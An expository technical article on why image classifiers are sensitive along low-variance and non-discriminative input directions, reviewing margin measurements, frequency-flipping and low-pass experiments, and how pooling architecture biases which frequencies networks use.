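# Neural network sensitivity along low-variance and non-discriminative input directions

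## What it means for a network to be sensitive in a direction

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a class, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure fits to labelled examples. A trained network is more sensitive to some changes in its input than to others. One change may leave the predicted class the same, while another of the same size, too faint for a person to notice, changes it from "cat" to "truck". Some of the changes that alter the prediction are in directions along which the training images barely differed, or differed in ways unrelated to their class. Researchers disagree about why training produces this sensitivity, and their explanations use a few definitions from geometry and statistics.

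An image can be treated as a point in space, with one coordinate per pixel value. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a point in 3,072 dimensions. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each is a point in 784 dimensions. A direction is a pattern of changes across all the pixels, scaled to length one. Moving an image along a direction means adding more and more of that pattern to it.

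### Classifiers, boundaries and perturbations

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier as a function f that gives each class a score, or logit. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs where their scores are equal, so an image that crosses it changes class.

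Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function measures how badly the network's outputs fit the labels, and gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving each weight a small step against the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Theorists often treat training as continuous by letting the step size shrink toward zero. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) does this with the rule θ′(t) = −∇L(θ(t)), where θ is the weights and L is the loss. Sensitivity, by contrast, is about what happens when the input image changes and the weights stay fixed.

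*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines an adversarial perturbation of an image x as a change δ that stays within a size limit and makes the network give x + δ a wrong class. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255 for each pixel value, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which no such δ exists. Researchers cannot try every δ, so they run several attack algorithms. These may miss a δ that works, so the reported figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

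Salvatore and colleagues report that a standard CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.78% of clean test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%. Defences have narrowed the gap between clean and robust accuracy but haven't closed it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, under the same limit of 8/255, for the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard RobustBench.

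### Gradient and margin

For two classes, let g(x) be the difference between their scores, so the boundary is where g is zero. The input gradient ∇g(x) is the vector of derivatives of g with respect to each pixel value. Its component along a direction v, v·∇g(x), measures local sensitivity in that direction, which is the rate at which g changes as the image starts to move along v.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues define the margin of an input x in a set of directions S as the Euclidean length of the shortest perturbation within S that changes the predicted class. They call this perturbation the minimal adversarial perturbation of x in S. To estimate margins, they use DeepFool, an algorithm that repeatedly replaces the decision boundary with a flat approximation and steps towards it, and they confine its steps to S. The length of any perturbation DeepFool finds is an upper bound on the margin,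 since a shorter perturbation may exist.

For a linear classifier g(x) = w·x + b, the gradient equals w everywhere, and the margin in a subspace S is |g(x)| divided by the length of the part of w that lies in S. Suppose g(x) = 6 and w has a component of 3 along one axis and 0.1 along another. The boundary is then 2 units away along the first axis and 60 units away along the other. If w has no component in S, no perturbation in S, however large, changes the class.

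The same formula explains why random noise is a poor attack. In D dimensions, the component of w along a random direction is typically only about 1/√D of the length of w. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so random noise would have to be around √3,072 ≈ 55 times as long as the best-aimed perturbation to change a linear classifier's output by the same amount.

Trained networks are not linear, but experiments find a similar unevenness in them. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) concludes that the boundary is close in a few directions and farther away in most. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) measures the unevenness for inputs with 784 dimensions. Removing the part of adversarial perturbations that lay in a certain seven-dimensional subspace eliminated about two thirds of their effect, while removing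 the part in a random seven-dimensional subspace eliminated almost none. The random result is expected because seven random directions out of 784 hold, on average, less than 1% of a perturbation's squared length.

For a nonlinear network, the linear formula survives as an approximation. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives it by replacing the curved boundary with a flat one that touches it, which gives

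distance to the boundary ≈ |g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖.

The distance has the gradient in its denominator, so a large gradient suggests a small margin. The estimate of the margin in a subspace uses only the part of the gradient that lies in that subspace.

It is only a suggestion, though, for two reasons. The first is that the numerator, g, can change along with the gradient. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes every gradient ten times as large, but the boundary stays where it was because g also grows tenfold. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* accordingly separates the logit margin, a gap between outputs, from the margin proper, which is a distance between inputs. Comparing gradients across networks without considering the size of their outputs can be badly misleading.

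The other reason is that a gradient describes the network at a single point. If g starts at 1, falls with a slope of 10 for the first 0.05 units along some direction, and then stays at 0.5, the formula puts the boundary 0.1 units away, but there is no boundary in that direction. The error is less extreme in practice. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) compared the estimate with distances found by a direct search. The estimate was significantly too short except for points within 0.01 of the boundary.

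The gradient at a point can also understate how sensitive a network is nearby. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A network built from these units is piecewise linear, so its slope is constant within each region of the input space but can change abruptly at the boundaries. An input can therefore lie in a region where the slope is nearly zero, right next to a region where it is steep. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) notes for this reason that a small gradient at a point does not guarantee that the loss stays small nearby.

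A bound on the slope throughout a neighbourhood of x can prove that sufficiently small perturbations leave the class unchanged. If g changes by at most K per unit of distance everywhere within a radius R of x, no perturbation shorter than both R and |g(x)|/K can bring g to zero. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a theorem of this kind. Proving that a small perturbation does change the class requires finding such a perturbation or making further assumptions about how smooth the network is.

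### How much the data vary along a direction

Gradient and margin describe the network. The data have a geometry of their own, which the covariance matrix summarizes. For N images x₁, …, x_N with average x̄, it is

C = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ.

The variance of the data along a direction v is the variance of the N numbers that measure how far each image lies along v. It equals vᵀCv. The eigenvectors of C are the principal components of the data, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance along it. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to all earlier ones. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, so each component accounts for a share of it.

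In image data, variance is distributed extremely unevenly across principal components. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 98 of the 3,072 components hold 90% of the variance on CIFAR-10, and 216 hold 95%. On MNIST, 86 of the 784 components hold 90%, and 153 hold 95%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) reports that the first 16 components of CIFAR-10 hold 72% of the variance and the last 1,024 hold 0.02%, so the average component in the first group has roughly 200,000 times the variance of the average component in the last.

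Some experiments replace principal components with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a fixed change of basis that splits an image into patterns of different frequencies, from broad gradients of light to fine pixel-by-pixel detail. The DCT is a good substitute because, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note, its basis is close to the principal components of natural images, the basis in which the images' coordinates are uncorrelated. Low frequencies correspond roughly to high variance.

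Counting components measures how well a flat subspace fits the data, but real images may lie near a curved surface with even fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images of a single CIFAR-10 class have an intrinsic dimension of about 20, meaning that about 20 numbers would be enough to specify a position among them. Their method tends to underestimate the dimension when samples are scarce. Researchers who picture the data this way call perturbations along the surface on-manifold and perturbations away from it off-manifold. Others use these terms for high-variance and low-variance directions respectively, which is equivalent only if the surface is nearly flat.

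### Variance and class information

The formula for C contains no labels, so C measures how much images differ along a direction but not whether that difference helps to tell a cat from a truck. A direction is discriminative if an input's position along it carries information about the class, and non-discriminative if it carries none. Low variance does not imply that a direction is non-discriminative, though discussions of low-variance directions often conflate the two properties.

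Prach and Lampert give an artificial dataset in which the coordinate with the least variance is the most useful for classification. Every input has many coordinates that are randomly +1 or −1, and one last coordinate that is +δ or −δ for some tiny δ. The label is the sign of the last coordinate, so a classifier that uses only that coordinate makes no errors and has a margin of δ. The large coordinates contain nearly all the variance. Together they also determine the label, but through a rule so complicated that learning it would take an enormous number of examples.

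Their measurements on CIFAR-10 show the same pattern, though less starkly. They projected the training and test images onto chosen sets of principal components and trained an ordinary convolutional network on the projected images. With components 1 to 16, which hold 72% of the variance, the network fitted at least 99% of the training images but classified only 43% of the test images correctly. With components 513 to 3,072, which hold about 2%, test accuracy was 85%. Even the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02%, gave 39%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. The comparison between 43% and 85% somewhat understates the class information in the high-variance components, because it sets 16 components against 2,560. The first 512 together gave 91%, so the high-variance components hold plenty of class information, but the experiment shows that the low-variance ones hold some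 too.

How closely variance tracks class information depends on the images. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, ran a similar test on TinyImageNet, a set of more varied photographs. Their network reached 45% test accuracy on the highest-variance components holding 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% on the lowest-variance components holding 20%. They found that variance and class information were much better aligned on images without backgrounds. This makes sense because sky, grass and walls fill much of a photograph and vary a great deal, while often giving little information about the object in front of them.

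A direction can therefore have high or low variance whether or not it carries class information. These examples are simplified, since features of real images seldom line up with a single direction.

| | Discriminative | Non-discriminative |
|---|---|---|
| **High variance** | Ink at the centre of an MNIST image, which most 1s have and most 0s lack | Overall brightness of a photograph, if every class appears in the same range of lighting |
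| **Low variance** | Fine surface texture, such as fur against painted metal | Faint camera noise that is alike in every class |
| **Zero variance** | Impossible, because a constant cannot separate classes | A corner pixel that is blank in every MNIST image |

Zero variance is the limiting case, and it occurs in real data. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports that 65 pixels in MNIST are zero in all 70,000 images. Experimenters can also create such directions deliberately. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues filtered CIFAR-10 to keep only a 16 by 16 block of low frequencies out of 32 by 32, which left three quarters of the 3,072 dimensions with no variation.

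Even slight variation in the training data along a direction can affect the loss, because a large enough weight can amplify it. But if the data do not vary along that direction at all, two networks that differ only in their response to changes along it give the same output on every training image, and so have the same training loss.

Two lines of work reach different conclusions about how networks behave in such directions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report from experiments that trained networks are approximately invariant to non-discriminative directions, and a direction in which the data never vary cannot be discriminative. Melamed and colleagues prove that two-layer ReLU networks trained on data confined to a subspace still have large input gradients perpendicular to that subspace after training. The experiments suggest that grey smudges in the always-blank corners of an MNIST digit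 should hardly affect the output, whereas the theorem suggests that a faint pattern across directions like these may be enough to change the predicted digit.

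## The view that boundaries form only along discriminative directions

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that trained networks are approximately invariant to non-discriminative directions because a network builds decision boundaries only where its training data contain features that separate the classes. Margins should then be small along discriminative directions and large along all others. Adversarial perturbations change the prediction, they argue, because they follow features that separate the classes in the training set but that people can't see, even though the perturbations look like meaningless noise to a person. On this view, a network is sensitive along a low-variance direction because that direction carries class information.

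A preprint by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues puts the idea as a formal hypothesis. Take a point z on the boundary between two classes, and consider the differences between training images of one class and training images of the other. The hypothesis is that some of these differences span a unique smallest set of directions F such that, for every input x close enough to z,

‖δ_F(x)‖ ≪ ‖δ_rest(x)‖.

Here ‖δ_F(x)‖ is the margin of x in F, and ‖δ_rest(x)‖ is its margin outside F. The set F can differ from one part of the boundary to another.

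### Measuring margins in chosen directions

To test the idea, they needed to know how far away the boundary is in one set of directions at a time. They used DeepFool, confined to a subspace S. With g, as before, the difference between two classes' scores, and p the part of its gradient that lies in S, each step is

−g(x) · p / ‖p‖²,

which has length |g(x)| / ‖p‖. With more than two classes, DeepFool works out the step for every rival class and takes the shortest.

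Many other attacks don't measure the distance to the boundary. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack in adversarial training, looks for the perturbation within a fixed size limit that raises the loss most. It can show whether a boundary lies within, say, 5 units, but margins of 12 and 100 would both appear as failed attacks. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues needed the distance itself, so they used a method that minimizes the length of the perturbation. They chose DeepFool because more elaborate minimizing attacks generally find very similar perturbations but take much more computation.

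The perturbed images could also leave the valid pixel range of 0 to 1. For example, a pixel could become brighter than white. This is reasonable for measuring distance to the boundary, but it means some of the margins are longer than any change a real image could undergo.

### A dataset with one class feature

Nobody knows in advance which directions in photographs are discriminative, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues began with artificial data in which they chose the discriminative direction themselves. Each input has 100 coordinates, of which one depends only on the class and the other 99 contain independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. They then randomly rotated the whole dataset so that the class feature wouldn't line up with any single input coordinate, which the network might favour.

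Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden layers of 500 units on 10,000 such inputs, without weight decay or other explicit regularization. The network classified every test input correctly. They then measured its margins for 1,000 inputs in four sets of directions and repeated the measurements for logistic regression, a linear classifier. The table gives the median margins, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

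| Directions searched | Ten-layer network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The class feature | 2.50 (1.74–3.22) | 2.49 (2.39–2.60) |
| All 99 directions perpendicular to the feature | 12.36 (4.85–31.60) | 38.3 (36.7–39.92) |
| A random 3-dimensional subspace perpendicular to the feature | 102.0 (30.68–229.5) | 192.98 (184.95–201.16) |
| A random 3-dimensional subspace with no restriction | 27.90 (17.21–80.61) | 12.08 (11.57–12.59) |

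The network's margin is smallest along the class feature, as the hypothesis predicts, but the size of the contrast depends on how many noise directions the search may combine. A search over 99 directions can add up many more small sensitivities than a search over three. For a linear classifier whose weights are spread evenly over the noise directions, going from 99 dimensions to three lengthens the margin by a factor of about √33, or 5.7. The network's margin grew from 12.36 to 102.0, a factor of about 8, so most of the increase comes from the number of dimensions.

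By the same linear approximation, a typical noise direction affects the network's output about one fiftieth as much as the class feature does, so the network is nearly invariant to any one of them. It is far less invariant to the combination of all 99 that affects the output most, which has about a fifth of the feature's effect.

The noise in a typical input has a length of about √99, or 10, slightly less than the median margin of 12.36. Two inputs of the same class differ by about 14 in these directions, because each has its own noise. A carefully aimed change can therefore alter the network's prediction even if it is shorter than the typical distance between two inputs of the same class. For one input in twenty, a change of 4.85 is enough. Random changes of that size hardly ever alter the prediction, since the network made no errors on the test set. The paper's phrase "approximately invariant"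 fairly describes the network's response to random noise but overstates its invariance to worst-case changes.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that even a linear classifier would not ignore the noise completely, and they prove it for a simple case. Suppose the weights w start at zero and take one gradient step that adds up yᵢxᵢ over all N training inputs, where yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the class. The feature makes the same contribution each time, so its weight grows to Nε, where ε is the size of the feature. In each noise direction the contributions are random and mostly cancel, but they leave a remainder of around √N times the noise's standard deviation σ. Over S noise directions, the squared ratio of the margin along the feature to the margin in the noise directions follows

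(σ² / Nε²) · χ²_S,

where χ²_S is a chi-squared variable with S degrees of freedom, whose average is S. The ratio shrinks as the training set grows but never reaches zero.

This explains only part of the network's sensitivity to noise. With 10,000 inputs and a feature of size 2.5, the formula puts the boundary about 25 times as far away in the 99 noise directions as along the feature. Logistic regression, which trains for much longer than one step, gave a ratio of about 15, and the deep network gave about 5. The deep network separated the classes perfectly, as a linear classifier can on these data, but it was about three times as sensitive to the noise as logistic regression.

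The unrestricted random subspace is misleading because it contains part of the class feature as well as noise. Three random dimensions out of 100 contain, on average, 3% of the squared length of the feature's direction, and this small overlap is enough for a perturbation to reach the boundary. If the boundary were flat and 2.5 units away along the feature, it would typically be 2.5 / √0.03 ≈ 14 units away in such a subspace. Logistic regression came close to this, with 12.08. The network's 27.90 is higher, possibly because its boundary is curved, but still far below the 102.0 in the subspace that excludes the feature. Almost every random subspace overlaps with the feature about equally, so comparing random subspaces with one another would show hardly any difference in margin. The method works only when the chosen directions roughly line up with the features.

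The median margin along the feature is half what the published formula implies. The formula puts the two classes at +ε and −ε along the feature, with ε = 5, so a boundary halfway between them would be 5 units from each. The reported median is 2.50, which the text gives as ε/2. The results for logistic regression suggest that the classes were at ±ε/2, so that ε is the gap between them. The model's margins imply that its weights on the noise are together about 0.065 times its weight on the feature. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 should then move the 5th and 95th percentiles of the feature margin about 0.11 away from the median, which is almost exactly the spread in the table. If the classes had been at ±5 and a rescaling had halved every distance, the spread would have been half as wide. The most likely explanation is therefore an error in the printed formula, which doesn't affect the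 comparison between directions.

A more serious weakness is that the class feature was also the direction of greatest variance. With values of ±2.5, its variance is 6.25, compared with 1 for each noise direction. A network that selected directions by variance alone would have produced similar margins. A second artificial dataset in the same paper, with two class features, is more informative on this point because at some settings the network used a feature with less variance than the noise.

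### Margins across image frequencies

For real images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the DCT to choose directions. They arranged its patterns in a square, with the lowest frequencies in one corner and the highest in the opposite corner, and moved a small window along the diagonal between them. At each position, they measured the margin, or distance to the boundary, within the window's frequencies. The resulting curve shows how the margin varies from low to high frequencies.

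They plotted these curves for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters to every part of an image. On MNIST and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, margins were small at low frequencies and much larger at high ones. At some frequencies, the median margin on MNIST was around 50. Two valid MNIST images can be at most 28 units apart, so the boundaries DeepFool found at those frequencies were typically farther away than any valid image.

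On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the margins of a DenseNet-121 network were only a few units at every frequency. High frequencies have very little variance in natural images, so the network was about as sensitive in low-variance directions as in high-variance ones. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that the network was using class information across the whole spectrum, including detail that people can't see. This fits Prach and Lampert's finding that a network can reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from low-variance components alone.

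The curves were similar for training and test images, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found the same broad trends in other convolutional networks trained on the same data. When they replaced the DCT with random directions, the differences between subspaces disappeared, as expected from the artificial data.

However, a margin curve can't confirm the hypothesis by itself. It shows the directions in which the boundaries are close, but inferring that the discriminative features lie along those directions would assume the conclusion. A flat curve like the one for CIFAR-10 is especially ambiguous, since it would also appear if the network's features were poorly aligned with the DCT basis. The next experiments therefore changed the images to test whether the margins changed accordingly.

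### Reversing the frequencies

The curves might arise because convolutional networks are built to respond to low frequencies, whatever the data contain. To test this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies of every image. They computed each image's DCT, flipped the grid of coefficients horizontally and vertically, and transformed the result back into pixels. The flipped images look like fine-grained static to a person, but the operation is reversible, so it moves information to different directions in the input space without removing any.

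They then trained new networks on the flipped images. On MNIST and ImageNet the margins flipped too, so the boundary was now close at high frequencies and far away at low ones. If the architecture alone had determined the margins, they would not have changed.

The architecture still seems to have some effect. The new curves did not exactly mirror the old ones, and the flipped images were mostly harder to learn. Accuracy was almost unchanged on MNIST, but it fell from 93.03% to 91.19% for DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, and from 76.15% to 68.12% for ResNet-50, another convolutional network, on ImageNet. The ImageNet comparison is rough, because Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues stopped training on the flipped images at epoch 68 of a planned 90 to save computing time. The CIFAR-10 margins are weak evidence, since a nearly flat curve looks much the same when reversed.

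Flipping moves the variance of the images and their class information together, so the high frequencies of a flipped image have both. The experiment shows that margins depend on the data, but not whether they depend on how much the data vary in a direction or on how much that variation reveals about the class.

### Removing and restoring frequencies

In their next experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed information instead of moving it. They trained a network on their low-pass version of CIFAR-10, which keeps only the low frequencies. If the ordinary network had boundaries at high frequencies because it used class information there, a network trained without those frequencies should have no boundaries there.

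DenseNet-121 behaved largely as they predicted. When they trained it from scratch on the low-pass images, its median margins at high frequencies were large enough to need a plot scale running up to 200, compared with a few units for the ordinary network. For comparison, two valid CIFAR-10 images are at most about 55 units apart. The network trained on low-pass images still classified 89.67% of the unfiltered test images correctly, about three percentage points fewer than the ordinary network. They also trained the ordinary network for a few more epochs on low-pass images only. Its high-frequency margins rose in the same way, and its accuracy on the unfiltered images was 90.79%.

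The accuracy figures provide evidence that doesn't depend on DeepFool. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that the network trained from scratch on low-pass images scored 88.51% on low-pass test images and 89.67% on the originals. Restoring the high frequencies, which the network had never seen in training, therefore didn't reduce its accuracy. Two other architectures, VGG-19 and ResNet-18, showed the same pattern.

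In the opposite test, the ordinary DenseNet-121 classified only 27.45% of low-pass images correctly, even though these keep the broad shapes and colours a person would rely on. Removing an image's high frequencies is equivalent to adding a perturbation made up entirely of those frequencies, and for most test images this perturbation was enough to push them across a boundary. The ordinary network therefore depended on high frequencies, which makes it hard to attribute the flat CIFAR-10 curve to a poor choice of basis.

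How much a network depends on them varies between architectures, though. The ordinary ResNet-18 classified 46.99% of the same low-pass images correctly, and the ordinary VGG-19 classified 61.4%. All three networks had learned from the same data, and their accuracies on normal images differed by less than four percentage points. Class information in the training set can't explain a difference this large, so something about the networks or their training must have influenced which of the available features they used.

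An experiment on MNIST supports the same point. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed a block of low frequencies from the digits and trained a ResNet-18 on what remained. It reached 98.71% accuracy on images filtered the same way, so the remaining frequencies contain nearly all the information needed to recognize a digit. A ResNet-18 trained on ordinary MNIST made almost no use of that information. It had large margins at high frequencies and classified only 15.73% of the filtered digits correctly.

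A direction can therefore be highly discriminative and still have a large margin. The hypothesis can only mean that a boundary requires a discriminative feature, not that a discriminative feature guarantees a boundary. This makes it less useful for prediction, because knowing all the class information in MNIST would not be enough to tell which frequencies a network would be sensitive to.

The network that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained first on ordinary images and then on low-pass ones lost its high-frequency boundaries once the data no longer contained high frequencies. They argue from this that boundaries exist only as long as training continues with the features that "hold them together". They connect this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned from earlier data when they train on new data.

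To follow the process in both directions, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on a mixture of low-pass CIFAR-10 images and high-pass ones, which keep only the finest detail. They then trained it for 30 epochs on the low-pass images alone and for another 30 on the mixture.

| Stage | Accuracy on low-pass images | Accuracy on high-pass images |
|---|---|---|
| After training on both | 86.59% | 57.29% |
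| After 30 more epochs on low-pass images only | 87.81% | 10.01% |
| After 30 more epochs on both | 86.1% | 59.11% |

In the middle stage, the network's accuracy on high-pass images was at chance, and its high-frequency margins had become very large. In the last stage, the accuracy recovered and the margins shrank again. The loss of the old high-frequency boundaries in the middle stage needs explaining, because they did not make the network any worse at classifying low-pass images and there was no obvious pressure to remove them.

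In these experiments, boundaries vanish when the features supporting them do, and weight decay is one possible cause. It shrinks all the weights a little at every step, so weights that the data no longer reinforce would gradually fade. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues list weight decay among the training settings for all their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and report no comparison without it, so the experiments don't establish whether weight decay or the new training data removes the boundaries.

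The invariance was also incomplete. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues write that no high-frequency perturbation could change the output of a network trained on low-pass images, but a footnote gives 5.05 as the 5th percentile of the margin in the highest band. For one test image in twenty, DeepFool therefore did find such a perturbation, with a length of about 5 or less. That is large for an adversarial attack, since the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows a length of at most 1.74 on CIFAR-10. But each measurement covered only one band, while the low-pass images left 2,304 dimensions empty. As the artificial data showed, searching many directions together can find much shorter perturbations than searching only a few. The large margins in single bands therefore do not directly contradict the proof by Melamed and colleagues that two-layer networks keep large gradients perpendicular to their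 data.

### Doubts about the measurements

In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, one referee was not convinced at first that discriminative features cause small margins, because the artificial data seemed too simple to rule out other causes in real images. After the authors replied, the referee considered this concern reasonably settled but still saw possible confounding factors. Another referee asked why CIFAR-10 behaved differently from the other datasets and whether its blurry images might be the reason. The experiments show that networks use the high frequencies of CIFAR-10, but they don't explain why networks don't do the same on MNIST, where high frequencies are also informative.

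The same sceptical referee asked whether DeepFool's errors might depend on how discriminative a direction is. There is some reason to worry about this, because DeepFool can only overestimate a margin and takes very long steps where the gradient is small. It could jump over a nearby boundary and stop at one much farther away. The overestimate would then be worst in the directions where the network seems most invariant, and the contrast between directions would look greater than it is. The accuracy tests on filtered images don't have this problem, but they measure how a network responds to the high frequencies of ordinary photographs, so they can't rule out that a small, well-chosen perturbation would change the network's classification.

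A third referee called the reliance on the DCT the paper's main limitation. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues accept that the DCT does not match the features perfectly, and expect a better basis to show a sharper division between small and large margins. Finding one is difficult because it requires knowing the features in advance. Without such a basis, a moderate margin in some frequency band could mean that the network is moderately sensitive to everything in the band, or that it is very sensitive to one pattern that lies partly outside it.

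All the image networks in the study were convolutional, and DenseNet-121, the newest of them, dates from 2017. Even these related designs differed widely on low-pass images, ranging from 27% to 61%, so the margin curves may look different for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another.

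## The view that architecture decides which directions a network uses

DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 and VGG-19 relied on high frequencies to very different degrees, although they were trained on the same photographs. The likely explanation is their architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections fixed before training. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, their second paper of 2020 after *Hold me tight!*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that each architecture separates classes more readily along some input directions than others, and that it is possible to work out the ranking before the network has seen any data.

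### A simple feature that large networks miss

Their main test uses artificial data with a single class feature, and what they vary is the direction of that feature. Each input is

x = εyv + w,

where y is the class (+1 or −1), v is a direction of length one and ε is the size of the feature. The term w is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction perpendicular to v, and it has no component along v. A classifier that uses only the position of x along v therefore never makes a mistake.

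The inputs were 32 by 32 pixel greyscale images, 10,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The main experiment set ε = 1 and σ = 3, so the variance was 1 along v and 9 along each of the other 1,023 directions. The class feature therefore had the least variance, whereas in *Hold me tight!* it had the most. In a typical input, the squared length of the noise was about 9,200 times that of the feature.

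For v, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used patterns from the Fourier basis, which are waves of a single frequency and orientation, much like DCT patterns. They made a separate dataset for each pattern and trained a new network on it. Logistic regression classified the test inputs perfectly for every pattern. The convolutional networks did well for some patterns and badly for many others, and DenseNet-121, a very large network, generalized for only a few. Yet all the convolutional networks except LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, fitted nearly 100% of their training inputs.

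A network that fits the training set but fails on new data from the same source must have separated the training inputs by accidental patterns in the noise. This is consistent with the original hypothesis that boundaries form only along discriminative directions. That hypothesis concerns differences between training images, and the noise happened to separate those. But it then allows boundaries along directions that carry no information about the class of any new image.

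Logistic regression had fewer ways to fail because it couldn't fit the training set from noise alone. A flat boundary almost never separates 10,000 randomly labelled points in 1,024 dimensions. But size doesn't explain the convolutional networks' failures. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before, also generalized perfectly in every direction tested, with three hidden layers of 500 units and about a million weights. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the convolutional networks' pooling layers, which shrink an image by merging neighbouring values, test accuracy rose and became nearly even across frequencies. Removing pooling increases the number of weights, so a smaller capacity for memorizing can't explain the improvement.

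The failures also depended on the amount of noise and data. Without noise, all the convolutional networks except LeNet generalized for every pattern. With enough training inputs, ResNet-18 generalized perfectly regardless of the feature's direction. So the architecture affects how much evidence a network needs to use a direction, but in these cases it did not prevent the network from using any direction.

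### How pooling favours some frequencies

Average pooling amounts to blurring the image with a filter m and then keeping one value out of every S. The second step causes aliasing, which makes different frequencies indistinguishable. For example, if the pixels in a row alternate between black and white, keeping every other pixel leaves a row of a single shade.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues work this out for a one-dimensional signal of D values, of which pooling leaves M = D/S. The strength of frequency t in the output is

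ẑ[t] = (1/√S) Σ m̂[t + kM] · x̂[t + kM], summed over k = 0, …, S − 1.

Here x̂[i] is the strength of frequency i in the input, and m̂[i] is the fraction of it that passes through the blur. Each output frequency is thus a sum of S input frequencies. If the class feature is a wave of frequency ℓ, pooling adds the noise from S − 1 other frequencies on top of it, and no later layer can take the two apart. A theorem in the paper gives the best accuracy that any classifier could then reach:

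accuracy = 1 − Q( (√2 ε / 2σ) · γ(ℓ) ), with γ²(ℓ) = S |m̂[ℓ]|² / Σ |m̂[ℓ + kM]|², summed over k = 1, …, S − 1.

Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, so accuracy is 50% when γ is zero and approaches 100% as γ grows.

For example, pooling that averages neighbouring pairs, with S = 2, folds a wave of 0.4 cycles per pixel onto the same output frequency as a wave of 0.1. The averaging passes 95% of the 0.1 wave and 31% of the 0.4 wave. Relative to the noise folded onto it, a class feature at 0.1 is therefore about three times as strong as it would be without the averaging, and one at 0.4 is about a third as strong.

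The constants in the formula are unreliable. The paper includes √2 in the main text but omits it when it restates the theorem in the appendix. The formula also has a factor S that should cancel, because pooling divides the feature and the noise by the same √S. Neither problem changes the ranking of the frequencies, which depends only on how well the blur passes each frequency and those that alias onto it.

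The theorem also assumes that the data reach the pooling layer unfiltered. In a real network, convolutional layers come first, and they could learn to suppress the noise that would otherwise fold onto the feature. To see whether training would find such filters, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues analyse the model

f(x) = θᵀA(m ⊙ φ ⊙ x),

in which x already stands for a list of frequencies and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The convolutional layers scale each frequency by a learned factor in φ, pooling scales it by m and folds the frequencies together through the matrix A, and the last layer applies the weights θ. If φ keeps frequency ℓ and sets all others to zero, aliasing does no harm. The best possible accuracy is therefore the same for every ℓ.

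The speed of learning is not the same, because it depends on the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes as φ changes. Averaged over random starting weights, the squared-error loss has a curvature due to the class feature, proportional to ε²m²[ℓ], and a curvature due to noise at every frequency i, proportional to σ²m²[i]. The ratio of the first to the largest of the second is

ζ(ℓ) = ε²m²[ℓ] / (σ² max(m²)).

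The most sharply curved direction of the loss limits how large a step gradient descent can take without overshooting. When ζ is large, that direction is the class feature's, and the network learns the feature quickly. When ζ is around 1 or less, the noise limits the step size, and the network learns the feature more slowly. For pooling in pairs with ε = 1 and σ = 0.5, ζ is 3.6 at 0.1 cycles per pixel and 0.38 at 0.4. At σ = 0.5, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found similar differences in real convolutional networks, which took much longer to reach a low training loss for some frequencies than for others.

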